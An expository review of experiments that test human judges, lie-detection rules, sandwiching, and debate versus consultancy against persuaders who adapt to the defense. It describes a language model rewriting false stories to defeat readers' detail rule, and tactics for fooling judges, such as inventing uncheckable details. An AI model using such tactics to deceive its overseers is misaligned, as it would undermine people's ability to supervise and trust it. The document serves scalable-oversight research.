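# Testing human judges against persuaders who adapt: experimental designs, results and reporting

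## Why a defense must be tested against someone who knows it

Research on adaptive persuaders examines how well people can tell true claims from false ones when the persuader has learned how those people decide. It draws on the psychology of lie detection and on scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety that studies how to supervise AI systems that may have more knowledge than their supervisors. Researchers in both fields look for aids that make people harder to fool, but they have mostly tested them on arguments from people or models with no knowledge of the aids.

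Lie detection is a simple example. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, had people rate only how detailed a statement was and treated detail as a sign of truth. Across nine experiments this rule separated lies from truths, while people who judged by intuition did no better than chance. A liar can obviously respond by adding detail, and Verschuere and colleagues expected liars with more at stake to try this. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, told a language model that readers would treat detail as a sign of truth and had it rewrite false stories accordingly. Readers who used the rule then did no better than chance.

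The readers in these experiments are judges, who must decide whether a claim or answer is correct, usually knowing less than the persuader who argues for it. A persuader is a person or model that tries to move the judge toward an assigned answer, true or false. A persuader with the false answer is a deceiver. The rule about detail is a human-side defense, meaning anything judges receive to help them resist false arguments.

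A static test of a defense uses arguments written by people who did not know of it. The early experiments on the detail rule were static, because their statements came from older studies whose participants could not have written with the rule in mind. In an adaptive test, the persuader may change its arguments in response to the defense, as the language model did. A static test can establish that a cue separates lies from truths when liars don't know of the defense, but not that the cue will keep working once the defense is in use and liars have a reason to fake it. Some cues may be too risky to fake. Kleinberg and colleagues point to earlier work on details that an investigator can check, where liars gain little from knowing the method because a false detail may expose them. Since some defenses may hold up against persuaders who know them, each defense needs its own adaptive test.

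### Kinds of human-side defense

Judges using a decision rule rely on one or a few features of an argument and ignore the rest. A warning tells them that someone may be trying to mislead them, and perhaps how. Training teaches them to recognize signs of deception. Verschuere and colleagues mention a method of assessing statements that takes three weeks to learn and covers 52 cues, and consider the gains from such programs limited. A questioning format gives judges a procedure for drawing out evidence, such as asking questions that a liar will not have prepared for. An opposing arguer has the knowledge and motive to show the judge what is wrong with a false argument.

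The main format with an opposing arguer is debate, in which two persuaders argue for opposing answers before one judge. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one persuader, who must argue for the false answer half the time.

These defenses differ in how easily a deceiver can adapt to them. A rule doesn't change while the deceiver finds ways around it, and a fixed list of questions is easier to prepare for once the deceiver knows it. In a debate, an opposing arguer can respond to whatever the deceiver changes, at least if the opponent is good enough to notice the change. That is a reason to expect debate to work better than a rule against a deceiver who adapts, though only an experiment can show whether it does.

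### Access, budget and the order of moves

Tests described as "adaptive" vary widely, and a defense can pass one and fail another. These tests differ in what the persuader knows, how much effort it can put into adapting, and whether the judges can adapt in response.

A persuader's access level is how much it knows about the defense and the judges. It may know nothing, have a description of the defense, see judges' verdicts, or see their confidence and reasons as well. Kleinberg and colleagues borrow terms from computer security, in which a white-box attacker knows the target's inner workings and a black-box attacker has no information about the target. Their own attack was grey-box, since the language model received a description of the judges' habit but never saw a judgment. Nobody has white-box access to a person, and the closest substitute is a judge who thinks aloud. *Debate Helps Supervise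 Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) came near to this. Its judges wrote comments and entered a probability for each answer in every round, and the debaters could read both before arguing further.

A deceiver also learns different things from a description of the defense than from a record of verdicts. A description lets the deceiver plan from the start, but the plan will fail if judges do not follow the rule described. Verdicts show what judges do, including habits that nobody wrote down, but the deceiver needs many verdicts to see a pattern.

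The adaptation budget is the number of attempts, hours, rounds of feedback or training steps that the persuader may use before the measured test. In the detail experiment it was close to the minimum, with one rewrite per story and no feedback, while attacks on machine classifiers may involve thousands of versions. A defense that fails against a small budget will also fail against a larger one, since the persuader need not use all of it, but holding against a small budget doesn't show that a defense would hold against a larger one. A claim that a defense "survived" therefore means little unless the budget is reported with it.

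Tests also differ in who moves last. In the static tests of the detail rule, the judges moved last, because the statements existed before the judges learned the rule. In the adaptive test, the deceiver moved last, because no one had warned the judges that a model might have altered the stories. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a warning might have weakened the attack. Michael and colleagues let both sides keep adapting. They revealed the correct answer after every debate so that judges could correct their habits, hoping to approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. A test in which the deceiver moves last suits a defense that will stay fixed for months, but it is too pessimistic where judges will hear about their mistakes.

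Most of the relevant experiments follow one of three designs.

| Design | Access level | Adaptation budget | Who moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told once | A description of the defense | One attempt or some preparation time, without feedback | The persuader, unless researchers also warn the judges |
| Learning over rounds | Verdicts, sometimes with confidence and reasons | A set number of rounds | Either side, depending on whether judges get feedback too |
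| Trained | Verdicts, often by way of a model that predicts them | Training steps, and the human verdicts behind them | The persuader, unless judges first practice on its new arguments |

In the designs without training, the persuader can be a person. Michael and colleagues recruited skilled humans, largely from a university debate team, to stand in for a more capable AI system.

### Sandwiching

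An experimenter can count a judge's mistakes only if somebody knows the right answers, but scalable oversight concerns cases where the judge does not know them. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the result only at the end. For medical advice, for example, people with no clinical training would try to get sound advice from a language model, and clinicians would grade the result.

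Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment on this plan, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from specialized exams. Others were about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants could consult for five minutes, too little time to read it all. The researchers relaxed the original proposal: participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts.

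On the exam questions, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the best version of the model scored 66% by itself. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Published estimates for experts were 90% on the exam questions and about 94% on the stories, so the assistant closed much of the gap between participants' unaided scores and the experts'. The study had only ten participants, and the researchers dropped two of them for doing too well unaided.

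The errors matter more than the gains for the study of defenses. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept false claims because the assistant made them sound confident and plausible. On the exam questions where the participants' pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, that vote was right only 81% of the time. The assistant had not been set up to deceive. It had no assigned false answer and gained nothing by being believed, so the experiment measured how people cope with an unreliable source but did not test how they cope with an opponent.

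Michael and colleagues added an opponent by having one persuader in every debate defend a wrong answer. The persuaders had read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and the short quotations the persuaders chose to reveal. The researchers could still score every decision against the answer key.

Sandwiching is meant to prepare for systems that no expert can check, but its experiments rely on experts who can check the answers. Cotra thought that if the same aids worked in several subjects, and for people at several levels of skill, there would be no particular reason for them to stop working just beyond the level of the best experts. A commenter on her post thought the most likely failure was a model whose work looks good to its supervisors without being good, and she agreed that this was a major problem. Adaptive tests examine this problem by giving a persuader a motive to look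 right and some means of finding out how, on questions where the experimenter can tell that it is wrong.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge can err by accepting a false answer (false acceptance) or rejecting a true one (false rejection). In one of the experiments on the detail rule, four interviewers questioned 44 people and decided on the spot whether each was lying. Verschuere and colleagues report 79% accuracy overall, but the interviewers recognized 91% of the truthful statements and only 67% of the deceptive ones. Their false acceptance rate was therefore 33%, compared with a false rejection rate of 9%.

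Overall accuracy can stay the same while one of these errors becomes more common and the other less common. Suppose judges see 100 true and 100 false answers. Without a warning, they accept 80 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones, which makes 140 correct decisions out of 200, or 70%. With a warning, they accept 60 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones, which is also 70%. The warning has halved the false acceptances and doubled the false rejections, making the judges more suspicious but no better at telling the answers apart. A reader who sees only the accuracy will conclude that the warning did nothing.

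Now suppose deceivers learn of the warning and find arguments that bring false acceptances back up to 40, while the judges remain as suspicious of true answers as the warning made them. Accuracy falls to 60%, lower than if nobody had warned the judges. Only the separate error rates show that the warning still makes judges reject more true answers but no longer reduces false acceptances.

A debate between a true and a false answer cannot give separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection, because a judge who picks the false answer also rejects the true one. Consultancy can, because the judge hears a case for one answer at a time. A low rate of false acceptance does not by itself show good judgment, since a judge who rejects everything has a rate of zero.

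### The precedent in machine-learning security

Researchers who defend machine-learning systems against hostile inputs have learned from repeated failures that static tests are unreliable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing a defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defenses, even though the defenders had attempted adaptive tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later examined 12 recent language-model defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success, but attacks fitted to the defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

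Those failure rates can't be assumed to apply to human judges. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computing it takes to break it. Human judgments are too expensive to assume that an attacker has an ample supply. Kleinberg and colleagues cite automated attacks on text classifiers that needed 140,000 queries. In their own study, they paid £1.50 for ten judgments, which took a typical participant 11 minutes. At that rate, 140,000 judgments would cost £21,000 and take about 2,600 hours.

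The answers would also be noisier than a machine's. In one online experiment, Verschuere and colleagues excluded 34 of 142 participants for failing attention checks. People also tire, so Michael and colleagues deducted a few points from a judge's score for every extra round the judge requested. Participants in the chat-assistant experiment could clear the assistant's memory of the conversation, but experimenters can't clear a judge's memory, which is why Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story. Judges who work together also talk to each other, so a trick that fools one of them may stop working on all of them within days.

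All this slows down a persuader who must find weaknesses by trial and error, and it gives judges chances to recover that a fixed classifier lacks. It helps much less when the persuader can read the rule in advance. The language model that defeated the detail rule, for example, had no verdicts to learn from and rewrote each story once.

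## Deceivers who are told how the judge decides

The simplest way to run an adaptive test is to describe the defense to deceivers before they speak or write. In a complete experiment, researchers brief some deceivers but not others, and some judges use the defense while others judge as they normally would. This gives four combinations, or cells. Most of the experiments described below leave out at least one cell, which limits what they can show.

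An invented example shows why the cells matter. Suppose that half the statements in each cell are true and half are false, and that judges reach these accuracies:

| | Judges without the rule | Judges with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deceivers not briefed | 52% | 68% |
| Deceivers briefed | 45% | 58% |

In the static test (top row), the rule raises judges' accuracy by 16 points, from 52% to 68%. Against briefed deceivers, it raises accuracy by 13 points, from 45% to 58%. Comparing these two gains gives the retained benefit. Both gains must be measured against unaided judges facing the same deceivers, because the briefing also produced lies that fool unaided judges more often. A researcher who tested only judges with the rule against briefed deceivers would have to compare their 58% with the 52% from the static test, and would wrongly conclude that the rule now adds only 6 points. If unaided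 judges had instead scored 58% against briefed deceivers, the rule would have added nothing, but the results for judges with the rule would have been the same.

Experiments should brief honest speakers as well as liars, because both will hear about a defense once it is in regular use, and honest speakers may also change what they say. An experiment that briefs only the liars can show them becoming as convincing as truth tellers, but it can't show whether truth tellers with the same information would regain their advantage.

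### Coaching liars to pass a content analysis

Forensic psychologists ran early versions of this design on Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA), a list of 19 features that trained raters look for in the transcript of a statement. Psychologists developed CBCA to assess children's testimony in trials for sexual offenses. It assumes that an account drawn from memory differs in content and quality from an invented one. Some features, such as reported conversation and unusual details, are supposed to be hard to make up. Liars tend to leave out others, such as self-corrections and admitted gaps in memory, because they think these look bad. Raters treat a statement with more of the 19 features as more credible.

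A liar who learns that raters count a memory gap in the speaker's favor can claim to have forgotten something. In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (CBCA), Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) tested whether liars could use such knowledge. They divided 45 people into three groups. The truth tellers watched a videotaped event and described it. The other two groups received only an outline of the event and had to describe it as though they had watched the tape. One of these two groups also learned about CBCA beforehand.

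The informed liars scored about as high on Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) as the truth tellers and significantly higher than the uninformed liars. A statistical classifier could not distinguish informed liars from truth tellers by their total scores, and a British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars' statements to be truthful. But the experiment had no informed truth tellers, so it can't show what happens when everybody knows the method. Judges working without CBCA might also have found the informed liars more convincing, but the experiment didn't include any.

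In *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues later coached both truth tellers and liars. Their 180 participants ranged from six-year-olds to undergraduates. The truth tellers played Connect 4 with an experimenter, and during the game someone came in and wiped formulas off the blackboard. The liars played no game and saw no visitor, but had to tell an interviewer the same story. Everyone was told that a detailed account was more likely to be believed. Half also received up to eight pieces of advice based on CBCA, such as reporting what people said and mentioning something unexpected. These participants then rehearsed with the experimenter, who prompted them for anything they had left out.

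The heavier coaching raised average CBCA scores from 6.12 to 6.79 on a 15-point scale. Truth tellers scored significantly higher than liars with light coaching (6.50 against 5.80), but not with heavy coaching. However, Vrij and colleagues tested whether coaching had changed the size of this gap and found no significant effect. The experiment therefore shows that coaching can raise scores, but not that it helps liars more than truth tellers. Even the lightly coached participants knew that detail would help them, so the comparison group was not entirely uninformed.

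The same interviews were also scored with Reality Monitoring, which nobody had been coached on, and the result was clearer. Raters using this method look for sights, sounds, places and times, which should be more common in memories of real events, and count the speaker's own reasoning as a sign of invention. CBCA coaching cut the gap between truth tellers and liars on this five-point scale from 1.30 to 0.65. Both the reduction and the remaining gap were significant. Liars' scores rose from 2.65 to 2.95, but truth tellers' scores fell from 3.95 to 3.60, so more than half of the narrowing came from truth tellers, and a study that coached only liars would have missed that part. Perhaps the advice to describe feelings and reactions led people to include more of their own thoughts.

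In all this work the judges were trained raters, and no one tested ordinary listeners on the same statements. *The effect of training in Criteria-Based Content Analysis* describes an experiment in which half of 114 student judges received CBCA training. All of them assessed six true and six invented accounts of traumatic experiences, either on video or in writing. Trained students who watched the videos did better than chance and better than each of the other three groups. That experiment varied the judges' training but not the speakers' knowledge, while the coaching experiments did the reverse, so neither kind can show how much of the training's benefit would remain if the liars had been coached.

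### Details that someone can check

The verifiability approach is a lie detection method in which raters count only the details that an investigator could check. A detail counts if an identifiable person took part in or witnessed the activity, or if there may be a record of it, such as a card payment or security footage. Truth tellers are expected to give more of these details than liars.

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *The verifiability approach*, collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who were innocent. They told half of the participants in advance that someone would check whether their statements were verifiable. The warning led truth tellers, but not liars, to give more checkable details, and it made the two groups easier to tell apart.

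This is probably because the two methods reward different things. A liar can claim a memory gap or invent a remark as easily as a truth teller can report a real one, so liars can raise their CBCA scores with some effort and little risk. Checkable details, however, are risky only for liars. If a man lies about buying a sandwich at a particular counter at noon, the person behind the counter may contradict him. He still needs detail to sound honest, so his best option is to offer details that no one can check, such as a rabbit that startled him in the park. Telling him that checkable details count doesn't remove the risk of being contradicted. Truth tellers can safely add checkable details that they might not otherwise have thought worth mentioning.

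If this explanation is right, a defense works against informed deceivers when the feature judges look for is harder to produce in a lie than in a true account. The number of features matters less. CBCA has 19, and liars could still raise their scores after a short lesson.

Later research supports the basic finding but shows a much smaller effect. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated the part of the experiment in which everyone received the warning. Their 34 liars stole and copied an exam, while 38 truth tellers went about their normal business on campus. All then wrote an account of the previous 15 minutes, and anyone whose account the interviewer believed would enter a draw for €35. The truth tellers gave an average of 7.2 checkable details and the liars 3.8, compared with 17.9 and 7.0 in the original experiment.

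Researchers usually express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The original experiment had a *d* of 1.14, which corresponds to about a 79% chance that a randomly chosen truth teller scores higher than a randomly chosen liar. The replication had a *d* of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.98), which corresponds to about a 64% chance. The replication can't show whether the warning helped, because it had no group without one.

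It also raised doubts about whether checkability is what separates the groups. The total number of details, checkable or not, separated them better (*d* = 0.80), as it had in the original data (1.56 against 1.14 for checkable details). The replication team suggested that investigators might as well count all details unless checkability proves to add something. That may be good advice for a static test, but the liars in both experiments had been warned only about checkable details. They could have safely raised the total by inventing details that no one can check. The total may have done better partly because liars had no particular reason to inflate it.

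Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, help show how far the method can be trusted. *The verifiability approach: A meta-analysis* (2021) combined 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants and found a difference of 0.42 on a measure close to *d*. The difference depended on whether people had received the warning. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2020) reports a larger effect when the statement was a suspect's alibi, but a smaller one when speakers had an incentive to appear credible. The smaller effect is worrying because liars outside the laboratory nearly always have such an incentive, usually a stronger one than a chance of winning €35.

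How hard it is to fake details also depends on whether the liar expects anyone to check them. In the replication, only 46% of participants thought it likely that the interviewer would check. A liar who expects no check can invent a named witness as freely as anything else. Some details also prove nothing even if they pass a check. CREST, a British research center on security threats, warns interviewers that a person named in an account may exist but not have been at the event. A careful liar could therefore fill a false story with real people and places. The experiments above left little room for this because liars had to account for a period of minutes. A persuader arguing about a long document or a scientific claim would have far more true material to choose from.

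### The detail rule against a language model

The detail rule that Verschuere and colleagues tested in 2023 gives liars no comparable reason to hold back, but it worked well against liars who were not adapting to it. In two online experiments with a combined 338 participants, truthful and deceptive statements differed by a *d* of 1.11 when readers rated detail and only 0.06 when they judged truthfulness directly. When these ratings were converted into decisions, those based on detail were right 65% to 67% of the time, and those based on direct judgments 50% to 52%.

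The rule works because it relies on a well-chosen cue and uses only one. When participants judged how often speakers looked away, a popular but poor sign of lying, the *d* was 0.21, compared with 1.73 when they judged detail. Adding other cues to detail made judges less accurate. In the larger of two experiments, accuracy was 66% with detail alone and 59% when people also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admitted memory gaps. People seem to have trouble combining cues, which is a drawback of adding them to make a rule harder to fake. Two of the added cues, unexpected complications and admitted memory gaps, are also already familiar from CBCA coaching.

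Kleinberg and colleagues used stories from an existing collection. Truth tellers had written about an event from the previous six months and then summarized it. Other people received the summaries and invented stories to fit them. The test set had 243 true stories and 262 invented ones, and a language model rewrote only the invented ones.

In the initial study, 981 people each rated ten stories on an 11-point scale. Some rated truthfulness and others rated only detail, and within each group some saw the original lies and others saw rewritten ones. For one set of rewrites, a model was asked only to make the stories appear truthful. For another, it was also told that liars avoid checkable details and that it had to add uncheckable ones. Neither set of instructions described the detail rule.

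A later study used a newer model and 302 new readers, all of whom applied the detail rule. The model was told about this rule for one set of rewrites. For the other set, it targeted a simple text classifier instead, and was given the classifier's ten most important word features and its estimate for each story. The table gives the difference between readers' ratings of true and false stories as *d*, which is negative when readers rated the false stories higher.

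| False stories | Rating truthfulness | Rating detail |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Rewritten to appear truthful | −0.25 | 0.21 |
| Rewritten with knowledge of the detail rule | Not tested | −0.04 |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | Not tested | 0.36 |

The paper's abstract lists *d* values of −0.07 and 0.30 among the results of aimed and misaimed attacks, but both are static baselines, measured on stories that no model had rewritten. Even on these stories, readers without a rule could not tell true from false (*d* = −0.07). Readers with the rule could, but a *d* of 0.30 means that a true story had only a 58% chance of being rated higher than a false one.

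When unaided readers' direct judgments start at chance, their accuracy has little room to fall, so staying at chance after an attack does not show that they can resist it. Their accuracy can still fall below chance, however. When the model had only tried to make the lies appear truthful, unaided readers found them significantly more truthful than the true stories.

The same attack lowered the detail rule's *d* from 0.30 to 0.21, which was no longer significantly above zero, and Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the rule had become ineffective. A study without unaided readers would have recorded only this fall. But unaided readers' performance fell more, so the rule's advantage over direct judgment was 0.37 with the original lies and 0.46 with the rewritten ones. Because the underlying estimates are uncertain, these rough differences don't show that the advantage grew, but they give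 no sign that it shrank.

According to the paper's text, readers' accuracy with either method fell to chance on the rewrites with uncheckable details. But the published averages for the detail rule imply a *d* of about 0.23, while the table gives 0.09, so these results are weak evidence.

The later study gives the clearest evidence that a description of the rule helps a deceiver. Readers using the same rule separated truth from lies when the model had rewritten the stories to fool the classifier (0.36), but not when it had rewritten them to fool the readers (−0.04), and the difference between the two attacks was significant. Rewriting by a language model therefore does not always defeat the rule. The study had no unaided readers, so it can't show how much of the rule's advantage over direct judgment remained. That hardly matters to someone who has to rely on the rule, because readers using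 it against the second attack scored at chance.

The model's rewrites averaged 242 words, about a third shorter than the true stories in the same test, yet readers rated them as equally detailed. They used rarer words than the rewrites aimed at the classifier, which may have made them seem more detailed. They also stayed close to the originals in meaning, and a separate group of readers found that they fit the original summaries about as well as the originals did. So the model seems to have made the same lies look more detailed rather than replacing them with different ones.

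The classifier's accuracy also depended on whom the rewriting was meant to fool. It correctly classified 64% of the original stories and 63% of those rewritten to fool people, but only 51% of those rewritten to fool the classifier itself. A more complex classifier, built on a language model, scored 78% on the original stories and 71% when the rewriting model had simply tried to make the lies appear truthful. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't test this classifier on lies rewritten specifically to fool it, so its higher score doesn't show that it would still detect them.

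The baseline for human readers was lower than in earlier work on the rule, where *d* was at least 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is because truthful writers may have forgotten details over the months and had no interviewer encouraging them to say more. The study therefore tested the rule where it was already weak. A larger difference in detail might be harder for a rewriting model to close without making the story much longer.

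None of these studies tested the language model against readers who rated how checkable a story was. In the 2023 experiments by Verschuere and colleagues, that rule did nearly as well as the detail rule, with a *d* of 1.05. But readers who only rate checkability never check anything, so the rule may not be safer than the detail rule, despite the experiments on the verifiability approach. A model could invent a witness and a card payment for each story, and unless somebody followed them up, these false details would raise the story's rating just as real ones would.

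### Inoculation and arguments the training did not cover

Older research tested defenses against unfamiliar arguments without briefing a persuader. In inoculation experiments, people read weak arguments against something they believe, usually with refutations, before they face stronger ones. The name comes from an analogy with vaccines that use a weakened virus to prepare the body.

If a test of inoculation uses the same arguments in the training and the later attack, people might pass it by remembering the refutations, without getting better at resisting persuasion in general. Papageorgis and McGuire therefore asked in 1961 whether the protection would extend to other arguments against the same belief. According to their abstract, quoted in University of Florida's *Inoculation and prebunking*, untrained people's beliefs were highly vulnerable to strong counterarguments. The training strengthened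 the beliefs directly and substantially reduced the effect of the later attack.

Testing judges on new arguments is better than testing them on the ones they practiced with, but the test is still static if whoever writes the arguments does not respond to the training. The new arguments then differ from the practiced ones in whatever way their writer chooses. A persuader who attacks the training would first read the refutations and look for what they leave open. It might concede every point the training refuted, to seem fair, and then rest its case on a different one. Or it might try to win the judge's trust by warning about manipulation in the training's own language. Resistance to arguments that are merely new is weak evidence of resistance to arguments built this way.

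Inoculation researchers measure a different outcome, too. They want people to keep a belief, so they count every refusal to change one's mind as a success. A judge must also be able to accept a correct argument. Someone who leaves the training suspicious of all counterarguments would do very well in an inoculation experiment but would make many false rejections as a judge. An adaptive test of such training would need both true and false arguments, with persuaders on both sides who know what the judges have learned.

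### One briefing and no feedback

In all of these briefing experiments, the deceiver had one attempt and no feedback. The detail rule failed even under these conditions. The verifiability approach succeeded, but it relies on liars fearing a check, and a liar who gave several false statements without being caught might stop fearing one. Only a test that gives deceivers feedback on each attempt could show whether the protection lasts.

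The result also depends on how well the deceiver understood the briefing. Vrij and colleagues found that coaching raised CBCA scores in every age group except the six- to eight-year-olds, whose scores hardly changed. These children had learned only three of the criteria, in a session of less than ten minutes. Vrij and colleagues thought that longer training might work, and the result does not show that CBCA is safe from coached children.

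For this reason, experimenters need to check whether the briefing changed what deceivers did. They can ask deceivers to explain the defense in their own words, and they can count the relevant features in the deceivers' statements. In the rewriting experiment, readers' ratings provided a partial check. Readers gave lies written to seem detailed an average of 6.93 for detail, compared with 6.53 for lies aimed at the classifier. If a defense still works but the briefed lies show no change in the relevant features, the deceivers may have misunderstood the briefing or decided that faking was too risky. Asking them afterwards which it was can help show whether the attack was weak or the defense was strong.

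## Paying skilled people to argue for false answers

Most of the liars in the briefing experiments were students with one attempt and little at stake, so a defense may have worked against them only because they weren't very good at lying. Researchers in scalable oversight wanted stronger opponents. Language models couldn't yet argue well, so the researchers had to recruit skilled people as stand-ins for more capable AI systems.

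### What a stand-in can show

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued for debate experiments with people in every role. The experiments were meant to prepare for debates in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Nobody knew whether people judge well enough for this to work, and the models of the time could not debate in ordinary language. By using human debaters, researchers could study the judges without waiting for better models.

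If a layperson cannot reliably get true answers by questioning a paid expert who may be lying, the same method is unlikely to work on a model that knows more and argues better, since the model would presumably be no easier to question. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI looked for methods that do work on experts in 2019.

A success is less informative than a failure. If the layperson gets true answers from the expert, the method has passed a test that may be easier than the one it was designed for. A success is therefore less reassuring if AI is now more persuasive than such experts, but a failure is bad news either way.

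The inference also depends on the experiment's setup. As in other sandwiching experiments, the experimenter must know the right answer and the persuader must know more than the judge. The judge must find the false answer plausible and be unable to close the knowledge gap easily. Irving and Askell add that a full proof of the answer should not fit within the length limit, or the honest side could write it out. But the judge must be able to check something. A debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless, because neither side could show that the other was lying.

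It is hard to get debaters to deceive as well as they can. An experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins, even though more practiced debaters would have learned to lie successfully. Irving and Askell suggest letting debaters practice against each other and keeping those who win most, though all of them might still miss a better strategy. Hiring experts in the subject doesn't solve the problem, because many have only practiced telling the truth.

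Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge believed the liar, but only because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. This means a judge can fail for reasons unrelated to the liar's skill. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions.

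### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The experiment by Michael and colleagues is the main precedent for this design. Its 19 participants took turns as persuaders and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal reasoning.

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and concerned science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. They paired the correct answer with the wrong answer that readers had most often named as the best distractor. Judges had almost no information at the start, and in 91% of debates they initially gave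 each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The interface checked and highlighted the quotations, so the judge knew the words were in the story but not what the debater had left out. A consultant had twice the space, so both formats allowed the same total amount of argument per round.

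The experiment compared two formats in which judges questioned people who knew the format and were trying to fool them. It had no static test with persuaders who didn't know the format, so it can't measure debate's retained benefit.

Two earlier studies by Parrish and colleagues used questions from the same collection and found no significant benefit from debate. Their judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and their debaters faced at most one rebuttal. Michael and colleagues suspect that skimming may have taught those judges more than the debaters did, and that debaters have less reason to avoid lying when they won't have to answer a second objection.

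### How the scores work

Michael and colleagues paid participants by the hour, regardless of their results. The incentive to win came from three leaderboards, which ranked people by their average scores as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters.

A judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends with 90% on the correct answer scores −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. If the same judge instead ends with 90% on the wrong answer, *p* is 0.1 and the score is −3.32 − 0.10 = −3.42.

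The logarithm makes this a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that judges get the best average score only by reporting what they really believe. Take a judge who thinks, correctly, that an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and leave out the charge for extra rounds:

| Probability reported | Score if the answer is right | Score if it is wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
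| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.79 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

A judge who is 80% confident but reports 99% gains about 0.3 if the answer is right and loses more than 4 if it is wrong. A fixed prize for correct verdicts would not discourage this exaggeration, because a judge who reports 51% would win the same amount as one who reports 99%.

Deducting 0.05 from a judge's score for each round keeps judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story. How much another round must help to justify the deduction depends on the judge's current confidence. Michael and colleagues calculate that a judge who is 90% sure should continue even if another round will raise their confidence by only two percentage points. But a judge at 50% would need the round to bring them to about 63%, because small changes in confidence near 50% barely affect the expected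 score.

A debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gave to the debater's own answer. Michael and colleagues did not penalize length, so that debaters who expected to lose would not try to lose quickly. If the judge ends at 90% for the true answer, the honest debater scores −0.15 and the dishonest one −3.32.

This rule rewards a deceiver for creating doubt as well as for winning. Raising the judge's probability for the false answer from 5% to 20% improves the deceiver's score by 2 points, and so does raising it from 20% to 80%, but only the second change leads the judge to accept the false answer. A deceiver with a weak case may therefore do best by making the judge less certain, which is worth studying but differs from getting a false answer accepted.

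### Results and errors

Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). They also needed fewer rounds in debate, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 in consultancy. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable or had doubtful answer keys.

The judges' scores make consultancy look worse than its 74% accuracy does. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, while a judge who entered 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Extra rounds account for at most about 0.2 of the loss in consultancies, so most of it came from judges being confidently wrong. Judges were also overconfident in human debates, where they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

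Michael and colleagues then sorted the wrong verdicts by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Each percentage is based on about 25 wrong verdicts, so they represent roughly 11 debates and 13 consultancies. The researchers who sorted the verdicts had also taken part as debaters and judges.

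Judges contributed to many of the debate errors. In 38% of these errors, they missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 33%, they stopped either after one round or as soon as they had changed their minds, so nobody had a chance to answer their latest reasoning. Making judges wait one more round in both situations would be an easy addition to the defense, though deceivers would know to prepare for it.

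### Does skill help debate and hurt consultancy?

Michael and colleagues argue that debate should get better as persuaders become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. A more skilled honest debater would miss less evidence, and a more skilled dishonest consultant would hide more of it. If that is right, debate is the better choice for supervising models that keep improving.

They tested the claim by running both formats with GPT-4, a language model that they considered a weaker persuader than their debaters.

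| Persuaders | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy | False acceptance in consultancy | False rejection in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 13% | 26% |
| Skilled people | 84% | 74% | 40% | About 12% |

The last figure assumes that half of the human consultants argued for the true answer.

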